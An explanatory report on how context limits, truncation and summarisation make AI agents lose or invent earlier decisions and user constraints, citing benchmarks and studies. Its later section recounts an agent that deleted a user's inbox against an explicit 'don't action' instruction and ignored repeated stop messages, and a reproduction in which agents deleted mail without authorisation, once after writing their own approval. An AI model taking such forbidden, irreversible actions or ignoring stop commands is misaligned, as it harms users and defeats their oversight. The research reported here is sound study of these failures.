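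Models did worse on longer inputs in all of Chroma's experiments, and the drop was larger when the hidden sentence had less in common with the question. In an extreme case from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Most NoLiMa questions need outside knowledge like this, so Chroma wrote its own questions and hidden sentences, varying how similar the sentences were to the questions.

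Agents probably face this difficulty often. A test log might record that B "drops writes when the connection pool is saturated". Forty steps later, the agent is looking for "a faster storage layer for checkout". The log should rule out B, but it shares no keywords with the agent's current problem.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the right answer but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the distractors included advice from a professor and the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An agent that can't find any result for B can rerun the load test and lose a few steps, but one that confidently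 and wrongly recalls that B passed may start a migration.

Another of Chroma's experiments resembles the shortened-prompt test for a decision that is visible but poorly used. It used 306 questions about chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. Each model answered once with a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did. Letting models reason before answering reduced the gap in performance but didn't eliminate it.

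### Where current models stand

The standard long-context test in 2026, MRCR v2, is harder than finding one hidden sentence. It inserts several requests and responses with the same format into a long text, and the model must then retrieve a particular one by its number in the sequence (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026). Developers mostly report the version with eight items.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported that the model, released in February 2026, scored 76% at a million tokens, against 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to R&D World, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company's current flagship scored 96.3% on the longest inputs. The table adds figures that AllThings.How took from Anthropic's documentation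 and others that CodingFleet, a software vendor, took from OpenAI's.

| Model | Shorter input | Longest input | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128K) | 26.3% (1M) | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 78.3% (1M) | AllThings.How |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% (1M) | AllThings.How |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% (256K–512K) | 36.6% (512K–1M) | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% (256K–512K) | 74.0% (512K–1M) | CodingFleet |
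| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |

All of these scores come from the developers, who test at different input lengths, and OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning effort. The improvement is still very large. Astra scored perfectly on this test between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so it did no worse on items in the middle of those inputs. Even if all its errors on the longest inputs involved items in the middle third, it would score about 89% on those items.

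Newer models aren't always better, though. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 on coding benchmarks but did far worse on MRCR, so upgrading a coding agent for its programming ability could have made it worse at finding its earlier decisions. The latest models from different companies are also hard to compare, because OpenAI gives no MRCR scores for its rivals and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists only one long-context test, ProgramBench.

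Tasks that chain several lookups remain harder. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a network of nodes labelled with random codes. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 97.7% at finding a node's parents in inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, but 80.0% at breadth-first search, which follows links outwards step by step. Chroma points out that longer GraphWalks inputs contain larger networks, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of a harder problem.

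MRCR prompts also specify exactly which item to find, so Astra's score doesn't show how well it would connect a log of dropped writes to a question about checkout storage. Chroma's evidence on questions that share few words with the relevant text comes from models more than a year older than Astra.

### An old decision and its correction

Suppose an agent chose library B for its speed, then ran a load test and wrote "Correction: use library A". Its context now contains both decisions, in similar words. If the agent later uses B, it has reversed a justified correction that was still in its context.

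An agent that has to find the latest of several similar statements faces a task like MRCR, except that nobody tells it how many statements there are or that it should look for the last one. Chroma's results suggest that 2025 models handled simple updates fairly well. Of the three kinds of LongMemEval question Chroma used, models generally did best on those about information that had changed. One distractor in Chroma's other experiment was also a superseded statement, in which the speaker used to think some advice was the best "but not anymore". If Chroma numbered the distractors in the order it listed them, this one wasn't among the two that appeared most often in wrong answers.

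A preference for recent text usually helps an agent follow its current decision, because corrections come after mistakes. It becomes a problem when the old decision reappears later in the context. For instance, the agent might open a design document from the first day of the project that still contains the line "database: B". The most recent mention of the database is then out of date, and the agent can tell only from the order in which the decisions were made.

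A new message can also make an agent drop earlier instructions that the user didn't mean to cancel. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a steering message (an instruction sent while the agent is working) as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. If a programmer who has insisted on library A writes "make the import faster", such an agent might switch to library B. OpenAI says Astra handles steering messages better but gives no figures.

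Even rare errors can matter over a long task. An agent that misreads a decision at 1% of steps has about a 33% chance of misreading it at least once in 40 steps, if the errors are independent. Independence is a strong assumption, because the context changes little from one step to the next. An agent that reads a passage correctly once will probably read it correctly again, and one that misreads it may keep misreading it.

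### How quickly a plan's influence fades

Recall tests show whether a model can find a decision when asked, but an agent has to use its decisions unprompted. Mehta and Datta (2026) studied unprompted use in *Plans Fade Fast* by measuring how much an agent's plan affects the model's internal state at later steps.

Mehta and Datta used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Before the agent's second action, they asked it to list its remaining steps, and the request and the plan stayed in its history. They then replayed the run without this exchange but kept all the observations, actions and written thoughts, including those that followed the plan.

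Before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state in both versions. This is a list of numbers that the model computes at each token and each layer, 8,192 of them in Llama-3.1-70B. They took it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its response. With h_A for the state with the plan exchange and h_B for the state without it, their measure of the difference is

1 − cos(h_A, h_B),

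which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Across 80 tasks and 15 layers, the average difference fell by a factor of 4.1, from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by a factor of 5.6 on 20 tasks. Before the plan, when both versions contained the same text, the difference was practically zero, as expected. All six types of household task showed a similar fall.

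The plan was still in the context at the second action, so deletion can't explain the drop. The model may have used the plan less once new text followed it. But by then the prompt without the plan also included the agent's first thought and action. If the plan was to heat an apple and the first thought was "I need to find an apple to heat", both prompts contained the main idea. The prompts also differ in length and structure, and at the first action one ends with a plan and the other with an observation. Mehta and Datta therefore claim only to measure the effect of keeping the whole exchange. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, they would need controls such as a shuffled plan or filler text of the same length.

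The first version of *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) called the drop evidence that standard agents don't carry plans forward as a persistent state. The current version is more cautious and says the drop doesn't mean that the model erased the plan. The first version also reported a 12.4-fold drop on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Mehta and Datta have since excluded that result because their software copied text containing the plan into the condition that was supposed to lack it.

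The claims about reasoning models are narrower too. These models reason at length before each action and often restate the plan, which puts it back into the version of the prompt that was meant to omit it. *Plans Don't Persist* described removing earlier reasoning from that version alone, and reported that this recovered 163% of the lost signal. But removing reasoning from only one version makes the two prompts differ in more than the plan, and the hidden states already differed before there was any plan. Mehta and Datta now claim no recovery. In a small exploratory test with another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the difference between the two versions grew over time instead of shrinking, so the Llama pattern isn't universal.

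### Hidden states and actions

A change in an agent's hidden state doesn't necessarily change what the agent does. For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the agent picks A if the first is positive and B if it is negative. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine distance of 1, but both lead to A. The states (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) have a cosine distance of only about 0.02, but they lead to different choices. A small difference could therefore change a close decision, while a large one might affect only the wording of a thought.

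The measurement also stops at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts writing. The model can attend to the plan again at every token of its thought and action, so a plan with little effect on that last token could still guide the response. Mehta and Datta discarded the model's output in the version without the plan, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would have acted differently. Measuring that would require sampling actions from both prompts, as in the test of restored history.

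They did look for a link to behaviour in 31 runs in which another language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. On average, the hidden-state difference fell below 0.05 about 4.5 steps before the first departure. This is weak evidence that fading causes departures, because the difference usually falls soon after the plan and so would often fall before a departure even if the two were unrelated. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the prompt changed the number of successes by at most one.

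Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent loses its history. With the full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. When the agent kept only its standing instructions and the four most recent messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. The success rate was 20.7% when it also kept the plan, and 24.7% with added reminders when a detector flagged that the plan had faded.

An earlier version of *Plans Don't Persist* attributed the 34.7-point drop to evicting the plan. The current version withdraws that explanation because the shortened context had also lost observations and actions. The methods kept different amounts of text, and Mehta and Datta couldn't calculate the statistical uncertainty without results for individual tasks, so they treat the numbers as descriptive. They suggest preserving the wider state of the task, including constraints, important tool results and unfinished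 subgoals. For example, an agent that remembers its plan to heat an apple also needs to know whether it has found one.

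## What happens to decisions when history is cut or summarised

When the context window runs short of space, the harness can clear old tool results, drop the oldest turns, remove the model's earlier reasoning, or replace all the older history with a summary. If an agent has tested two database libraries and chosen A, what remains in context about that choice depends on the method.

| Operation | The decision to use A | The reason (B corrupts records) | Failed attempts |
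|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results | Stays in the agent's own messages | Stays only if the agent wrote it out | The command stays, the error message goes |
| Dropping the oldest turns | Goes, though the code still uses A | Goes | Command and error go together |
| Removing earlier reasoning | Stays in messages and tool calls | The log stays, the argument from it goes | Command and error stay, the diagnosis goes |
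| Compaction | Depends on the summariser | Depends on the summariser | Depends on the summariser |

### Deleting text by rule

Clearing tool results frees a lot of space and keeps what the agent wrote, but it can remove the evidence behind a decision. For example, the context may show that the agent ran a load test on option B, but not the result. Little is lost if the agent wrote "B loses records under load, so A" before moving on. If it went straight from the log to editing code, the context no longer contains its reason for choosing A. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a fixed rule can't identify which evidence will matter later, and that the agent can't inspect the statistics the rule acts on.

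The harness that Min and colleagues tested deletes whole turns, starting with the oldest, but always keeps the standing instructions, the original task and the latest turn. An early decision therefore disappears completely while recent work stays word for word. For example, an agent may be writing code for library A with no record of having chosen it. It will probably keep using A, because every recent turn does, until something raises the question of which library to use.

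Earlier reasoning is often the only text that explains how the log led to the choice. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) remove it first from the agent's exploratory work, arguing that later tool calls and decisions already reflect its conclusions. This is less true of rejected options. A thought such as "C would also work, but its licence is a problem" leads to no tool call, so deleting it removes the only mention of C.

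Their system addresses cases where a decision stays in context after the reasons for it have been deleted. As the agent works, it labels each stretch as exploration or action, and for each action it names the explorations it relied on. When the text exceeds the budget, a fixed algorithm deletes from the oldest finished action first, starting with bulky output such as search results, then smaller results, then the whole stretch. It can't delete an exploration until it has deleted every action that relied on it. In the library project, it would delete the edits that introduced A before deleting the load test. The agent might lose the record of choosing A, but it would still have the evidence for choosing it again. This order is safer unless the options were almost equally good, as with how to name database tables.

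The protection depends on the agent's labels. If the agent doesn't list the load test as something its edits relied on, the algorithm may delete the test and keep the edits. The evidence so far is also limited. Semenov and Dorofeev ran 89 tasks one after another in a single session of 80 million tokens and found no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task. But tasks that can be solved in separate sessions don't need each other's history, so the run provides little evidence about whether early decisions are preserved.

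### How compaction proceeds

Agents usually compact a conversation when it reaches a set length. Earendil's Pi checks the length when a turn ends, and compacts mid-turn only if the model rejects a request as too long. Semenov and Dorofeev put the usual threshold at 70–90% of the context window, but some agents compact far earlier to avoid context rot. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. At such thresholds, a long task is summarised many times.

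The harness then sends the old turns to a model with a prompt to summarise them. Pi's prompt describes this model as a context summarisation assistant instead of a coding assistant, and the request can go to a different model from the one doing the work. Earendil compares a good summary to the briefing that one shift gives the next.

The wording of the summarisation prompt affects what survives. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* surveys 29 prompts, of which 18 include an instruction to record decisions, but only nine of those also cover the rationale. The prompts in Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's software kit cover both, while the one in OpenAI's Codex CLI covers only decisions. A "database: library A" entry with no reason may therefore be exactly what the developer requested.

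OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, has used both approaches. Under one of its prompts, the summariser must record each decision with a "brief rationale" and preserve everything in the previous summary, though it may remove what is no longer relevant. The "safeguard" mode that new installations use has headings for decisions, open to-dos, constraints, pending requests and exact identifiers. Its instructions don't require reasons, and the summariser must prune stale or superseded details, which could include a load test of B once the project runs on A.

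Summaries can easily omit failures that the agent has already got past. OpenClaw's older prompt has a heading for issues that prevent progress, but B's corruption no longer prevented progress once the agent picked A. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, comes closer to covering this case because its prompt calls for every completed action with its outcome, and for important decisions with "WHY they were made".

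The agent then continues from the summary and the recent turns. Hermes adds a notice before the summary that the summary is background reference, not instructions, and that the agent should avoid repeating the work described there.

### Truncation against summaries

Min and colleagues found that summarising old turns beat dropping them only at the tightest token budget they tested, although a summary should in principle keep some trace of everything important. They compared the two methods on 147 AppWorld tasks, using MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summariser and a compaction loop adapted from OpenClaw. At budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation matched or slightly beat summaries. At the tightest budget, which was below 4,000 tokens, the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. Keeping the full history beat both methods.

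Two features of the set-up favour truncation. An AppWorld agent can query the apps again, so it can recover a deleted observation in a few extra steps. The tasks are also short. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, *Prune the Summary, Not the History* found that the same model's uncompressed context peaked at about 13,800 tokens on average, so many runs would fit within a 16,000-token budget.

The ranking also changes with the task and the model. On 168 test tasks with a budget of about 4,000 tokens, truncation did better than OpenClaw's summaries on easy and medium tasks but solved only 33.3% of the hard ones, against 60.3% with summaries. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, truncation did better overall. These results don't establish that truncation is generally as good as summarising. But truncation keeps the exact wording of recent turns, which summaries can lose, and on short tasks this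 can outweigh the loss of everything older.

Shortening the context also made results less repeatable. Min and colleagues ran each of the 168 test tasks twice. With the full history, the agent solved 16.6% of tasks in exactly one of the two runs (94.0% solved at least once minus 77.4% solved both times). With OpenClaw's summaries, that share rose to 23.8% (83.3% minus 59.5%). The summaries made the agent inconsistent on some tasks that it had solved reliably with the full history. These figures measure variation between runs and don't show whether the agent reversed its choices within a run.

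The decision to stop is a closer example of a settled question that an agent reopens. Min and colleagues tested it at the final decision of each run that had gone through a compaction. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had the summary, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with a truncated history. It ended the task in the required form in 37.3%, 60.6% and 68.1% of samples, respectively. With the summary, the agent more often kept acting or added an answer that the task didn't call for. It also ended the task less often with the summary at budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

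### What happens to recent events

A summary can weaken the effect of recent information on an agent's choices, even when it still mentions that information. For each compaction, Min and colleagues separated the previous summary from the turns added since, then built three versions of the context. One kept the new turns verbatim after the old summary, one folded them into an updated summary, and one left them out. The total variation distance from the choices made with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.149 with the new turns verbatim, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 with the new turns omitted.

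Omitting the new turns adds 0.289 − 0.149 = 0.140 to the distance from the full history, and summarising them adds 0.233 − 0.149 = 0.084. By this measure, the summary loses 0.084/0.140, or 60%, of the effect the new turns should have had. This figure is rough, because two contexts can be equally far from the full history in different directions. But it suggests that if an agent runs a load test and compacts its context before acting on the result, it may behave more as if it had never run the test than as if the log were still in its context.

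The sampled actions in these comparisons were never carried out, so Min and colleagues also restored AppWorld to its state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with and without the compaction, for 4,640 continuations in total. At the first action after compaction, the agent produced 10.8 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations than it did without compaction. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3.1 per 100 at that action, but rose by more at the next and stayed higher afterwards. The agent probably acts on a state it no longer knows well, hits an error, and then looks up information it had already found.

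Repeating a query can prevent a reversal by recovering the evidence for the earlier choice, and is not itself a reversal. But if the reason for a choice exists only in the conversation, such as a remark by the programmer, the agent can't recover it with a query.

Min and colleagues say their experiments don't fully separate the possible causes. The summary may have omitted the information, distorted how far the task had progressed, or kept the information in a form that the agent used poorly. They call the study preliminary, and its token budgets are far smaller than the million-token windows of current models.

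### Entries with no source

A summary can also contain things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, which has the same first author, examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote on AppWorld using OpenClaw's safeguard prompt. A separate model, Jev, estimated the probability that each entry had a source in the environment's output or in the previous summary.

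| Section of the summary | Entries with no source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

These are upper bounds, because Jev is biased towards finding no source. The user's instruction also didn't count as a source, so an entry that only restated it would fail the test, and OpenClaw's harness puts the task itself at the top of the pending requests. Entries without a source were almost as accurate as those with one (90.6% correct, against 92.2%). Such an entry can be the summariser's own reading of what should happen next, as with the to-do "report the transaction number".

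The summariser mostly replaces such readings rather than adding to them. Only 20.5% of the decisions and to-dos without a source were still in the next summary, yet every summary contained about four of them because the summariser wrote new ones each time. Entries with a source lasted only slightly better, at 22.6%. Some of this turnover is healthy, since finished to-dos should disappear, and some is only rewording, because a reworded entry counted as gone. Even so, the agent gets a largely rewritten account of its decisions and plans at every compaction, so it could change direction each time without contradicting its current summary.

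To see whether this did harm, annotators traced failed runs from the failed check back to the action that caused it. They excluded nine runs of a task whose reference solution was wrong. In 29 of the remaining 35 runs, the action followed a particular entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any output and 3 contradicted an output. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

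The 29 failures aren't independent, since one scenario accounts for nine of the 35. Counting each scenario and type of failure once leaves 15 of 19. The annotators were also language models, although two rounds of annotation agreed on every run about whether the action followed an entry. More importantly, an agent that followed an entry might have made the same mistake with the full history. Runs with the same entry can also end differently. One user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today", and the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. In two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of marking it "no", but in the third it succeeded with the same entry.

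### Forgotten and invented decisions

An agent that has forgotten a decision has a gap, which it may notice and fill from the repository or by deciding again.

If a summary contains an invented decision, such as "next step: migrate to B", the agent has no reason to look for one, because it already appears to have it. It may follow the entry even where it would have chosen A with no record. Restoring the load-test log is enough if the agent has only forgotten the reason for its choice, but if the summary also contains an invented instruction to migrate, somebody has to remove that instruction because it conflicts with the log.

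Chen and colleagues give an example in which the summariser effectively reversed an agent's plan. The agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. It had finished the first file and only needed to leave the second alone, but the summary contained an instruction to remove the function "everywhere". The agent followed the plan as it appeared in its visible context and removed the calls from the second file too, and the tests failed.

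It isn't clear how common invention is compared with omission. Chen and colleagues attribute about 90% of the compaction failures in their coding and web-browsing runs to omissions, whereas most of the AppWorld failures followed entries that had no source. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also counted failures differently. In the movie example, the summary omitted the condition about the friend's request, and the shortened instruction then became an entry for the agent to carry out, so the failure could be counted as either type.

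### Checking a summary before using it

One remedy for invented entries is to delete them. After each compaction, the method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* gives Jev the entries with the relevant passages of output and removes those that score below 0.5. On the AppWorld test tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, pruning raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% with the full history. Gains in the other three combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 2.1 to 7.1 points. When the summarising model judged the entries instead of Jev, results were worse than with unpruned summaries in three of the four combinations.

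An entry can have a source and still be false, and four of the 29 harmful entries had one. The check also counts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that gets past the judge once has support the next time.

The method may also delete the record of an agent's choice between nearly equal options, because such a choice may have no source. For example, the load test is the source for "Use A because B corrupts records", but the agent simply picked "Name tables in the singular". In the experiments, pruning kept between 84.2% and 92.5% of entries under "decisions". The tasks were single instructions that stayed visible throughout, so the agent could recover much of what pruning removed.

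*Slipstream* also checks for omissions, by comparing the summary with what the agent does next. Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its original context while another process writes the summary. The agent takes two to four more steps on average in that time, and these steps are a fair test of the summary because the agent takes them without seeing it. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

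Writing the summary in parallel and checking it before accepting it raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. The gain over ordinary compaction was 6.4 to 8.8 percentage points, with the largest from 22.0% to 30.8%. Accepting the parallel summary unchecked gave almost no improvement in accuracy, so the gain came from the check. On web browsing tasks, the gains were smaller, at 1.3 to 4.6 points.

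The check covers only what the agent uses in those few steps. Chen and colleagues found that 88% of compaction errors in coding first showed within three steps, and nearly all of those in browsing showed within one. But the load test on B matters forty steps later, when the agent looks for a faster storage layer. If the agent is fixing an import when the compaction runs, it won't mention B in its next three steps, and the judge will accept a summary that leaves B out.

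Min and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to improve the summary prompt rather than individual summaries. Their method, TRACE, generates three summaries at each of 12 compactions, runs the agent from each summary, and ranks the summaries by how many blocked or repeated actions follow. A language model then uses the better and worse summaries to propose new prompts, and TRACE keeps the prompt that performs best on development tasks. With MiniMax-M3, this raised the share of test tasks solved in both runs from 59.5% to 67.3%. The share with the full history was 77.4%.

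The same prompt helped Kimi-K2.7-Code even more, raising it slightly above its full-history score. Part of the improvement may come from knowledge of the benchmark, since the optimised prompt explains which AppWorld app holds contacts, how logins work and which call ends a task. It also tells the summariser to keep results rather than the inputs behind them, and to drop a decision if its consequence already appears elsewhere in the summary. Those rules suit AppWorld, but they might discard the evidence against library B. TRACE wouldn't detect the damage, because an agent that migrates to B without an error or a repeated call gets a perfect score. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss this kind of silent corruption.

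### Keeping the original within reach

Checking a summary reduces its errors, and archiving the original history makes it possible to repair those that remain. *ReFold* (2026) shortens the model's input by removing duplicates and folding old turns, but never alters the stored history. It creates each shortened version from the original, which avoids making summaries from earlier summaries.

Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, lets the agent choose what to remove from its context. It divides the context into numbered blocks and adds a dashboard that lists each block's size and age and the space remaining. The agent can archive a block, which replaces it with a short description and a file path, and can read the exact text back later. If the context exceeds the budget, the harness disables ordinary tools until the agent has made room. On LOCA-Bench, whose runs reach about a million tokens, VISTA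 solved 38 of 75 tasks, compared with 32 for Claude Code and 17 for a plain loop. Removing the dashboard made results worse even when the agent could still archive blocks.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an agent with an archive can be guaranteed to answer correctly where any summary of limited size must often fail. In their proof, the agent learns which block it needs and then fetches it, but an agent about to reverse a decision gets no such notice. It reads in its context that B is faster, which seems to settle the matter, and the archived load test is one file path among many. Whether the agent opens it depends on the short description it wrote when it archived the block. The agent would probably stop the migration if it had written "Load test, library B: corrupts records", but probably not if it had written "test output, step 12".

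*You don't need long context* (2026) separates information that has to be in the context from information that an agent can look up when needed, such as the result of an old coin toss. The evidence behind a settled choice seems to be something the agent can look up, but the agent needs it most when it has forgotten that the question was settled, and then it may not know to look.

### Training models to continue from summaries

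Most models are trained to act with their full history and then have to work from summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the summariser matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent's success rate on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

They then trained the model both to act and to summarise. During training, the agent works until its window is nearly full, writes a summary and continues from it, up to three times. The reward for both the actions and the summaries depends only on the final result of the task. For a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, success with compaction rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on the SWE-bench sample and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

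Practice at working from summaries accounts for most of the gain on SWE-bench. A version trained on compacted histories, but without rewards for the summaries themselves, reached 64.5% there. It reached only 21.7% on Terminal-Bench, so the gain on that benchmark came from rewarding the summaries. Summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when they were rewarded and shrank when they weren't. Ordinary training without compaction slightly lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score with compaction, from 50.5% to 48.2%, but improved GLM-4.5-Air.

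A reward for the final result penalises a reversal only if the reversal makes the task fail. An agent that migrates from library A to library B and back, and passes the tests within its 250 turns, gets the same reward as one that never switched. On a benchmark where either library would pass, this reward doesn't train agents to stick to a choice.

*REMORY* (2026) trains for something closer to consistency. It uses a separate network to turn the history and its summary into a limited number of "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers instead of words, and appends them to the summary. The network is trained to make the unchanged model continue as it would have with the full history, which is the same comparison as in the test of restoring lost text. *REMORY* reports consistent gains on agent benchmarks with two open models. But people can't read soft tokens, so a programmer who wants to know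 why the agent switched to B could inspect only the written part of its memory.

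## Which commitments survive compaction and which are dropped

The agent chose the database library itself, but agents also have to keep to choices their users have made, such as "don't touch the payment code" or "ask me before you delete anything". Summaries drop instructions like these much more often than they drop the task itself.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, posted that her OpenClaw agent had deleted mail from her inbox against her instructions. She had asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots of the chat. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on its keep list. Yue replied "Do not do that",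 then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

The agent had handled a small test inbox correctly for weeks, but Yue's real inbox was large enough to fill the context, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction when the harness compacted it. This is a plausible inference, but the accounts quote only her posts and screenshots, not the summary, so outsiders can't check what the summary contained. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, someone suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured this part out yet. The agent later wrote that it had violated her instructions, but this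 tells us little about what was in its context during the deletions, because Yue had objected several times by then and a model could infer from her objections that it had broken a rule.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent while it was deleting her emails. They may have reached the model late. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", and none of her messages was exactly that.

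If compaction was the cause, the mention of a keep list suggests the loss was selective. The agent still had the results of its sorting but no longer acted on the instruction to wait.

### Reproducing the deletions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The delete tool had no approval step, so only the instruction prevented the agent from using it.

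When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it with Pi's compaction prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The agent then continued from the summary and a scripted message, such as "Keep going", that didn't authorise any deletion. Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries and continued from each with five different messages, for a total of 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it deleted mail afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary still contained the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 2 of those (8%). It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%).

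This is a large difference, but the sessions aren't independent. The 25 sessions that kept the instruction come from five summaries, and the 28 with deletions could come from as few as six of the other 15. Summaries that lost the instruction may also have differed in other ways. One also recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which would encourage deletion by itself.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by continuing from the same summaries and mailbox state, but repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since nothing else changed, the missing instruction accounts for more than half of the violations.

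Losing the instruction doesn't account for the other 13 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. A summary that describes the task as deleting mail could still outweigh a reminder not to delete it. Losing the instruction didn't always lead to a violation either. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without it.

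The comparison of 0 with 30 is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent was further through the inbox after compaction and had more candidates to delete. No sessions continued past 100,000 tokens with the full history, so there is nothing to compare at that stage. The test of the repeated instruction avoids this problem because it compares sessions at the same stage.

### How often summaries keep a constraint

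Wang and colleagues call such an instruction a side constraint. It governs how the system carries out a task, continues to apply in later turns, and could be dropped without changing the main goal. Their test suite, CONPACT, has 15 side constraints, such as "draft emails but let me send them", "use metric units" and "restate my question before answering".

The researchers inserted each constraint into the first user message of 150 long histories, 50 each from chats, tool use and web research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still included the constraint. Its judgments matched a human annotator's in all 50 cases the annotator checked.

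On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction. This is the unweighted mean of 24 combinations of compaction method and source, whose results ranged from 0% to 98%. The mean includes two methods that kept almost nothing because they don't write summaries, one of which keeps only the last five turns. The open-weight models that wrote summaries kept about 9% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini, which worked on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept about 50%.

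Even GPT-5.4-mini did not keep constraints reliably. With Pi's prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences, it kept 98% of the constraints in the research histories and 88% in the tool-use histories, but only 7% in the chat histories. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining conversations on similar topics, about 128 of them in the 100,000-token version. A summariser could easily treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last, even though the constraints began with "For the rest of this session".

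Retention fell as histories grew longer. It reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens the best open-weight set-up, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt, retained 36%. Its average summary grew only from 533 tokens to 631, so ten times as much material had to fit into nearly the same space.

Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. The same set-up kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message. There was no dip in the middle like the one Liu and colleagues found for retrieval. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised retention for the first message to 59% but barely changed it for the last, at 81%. Wang and colleagues conclude that retention depends on the distance between the constraint and the request to summarise, which comes at the end. Users tend to state their conditions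 at the start, where they are most likely to be dropped.

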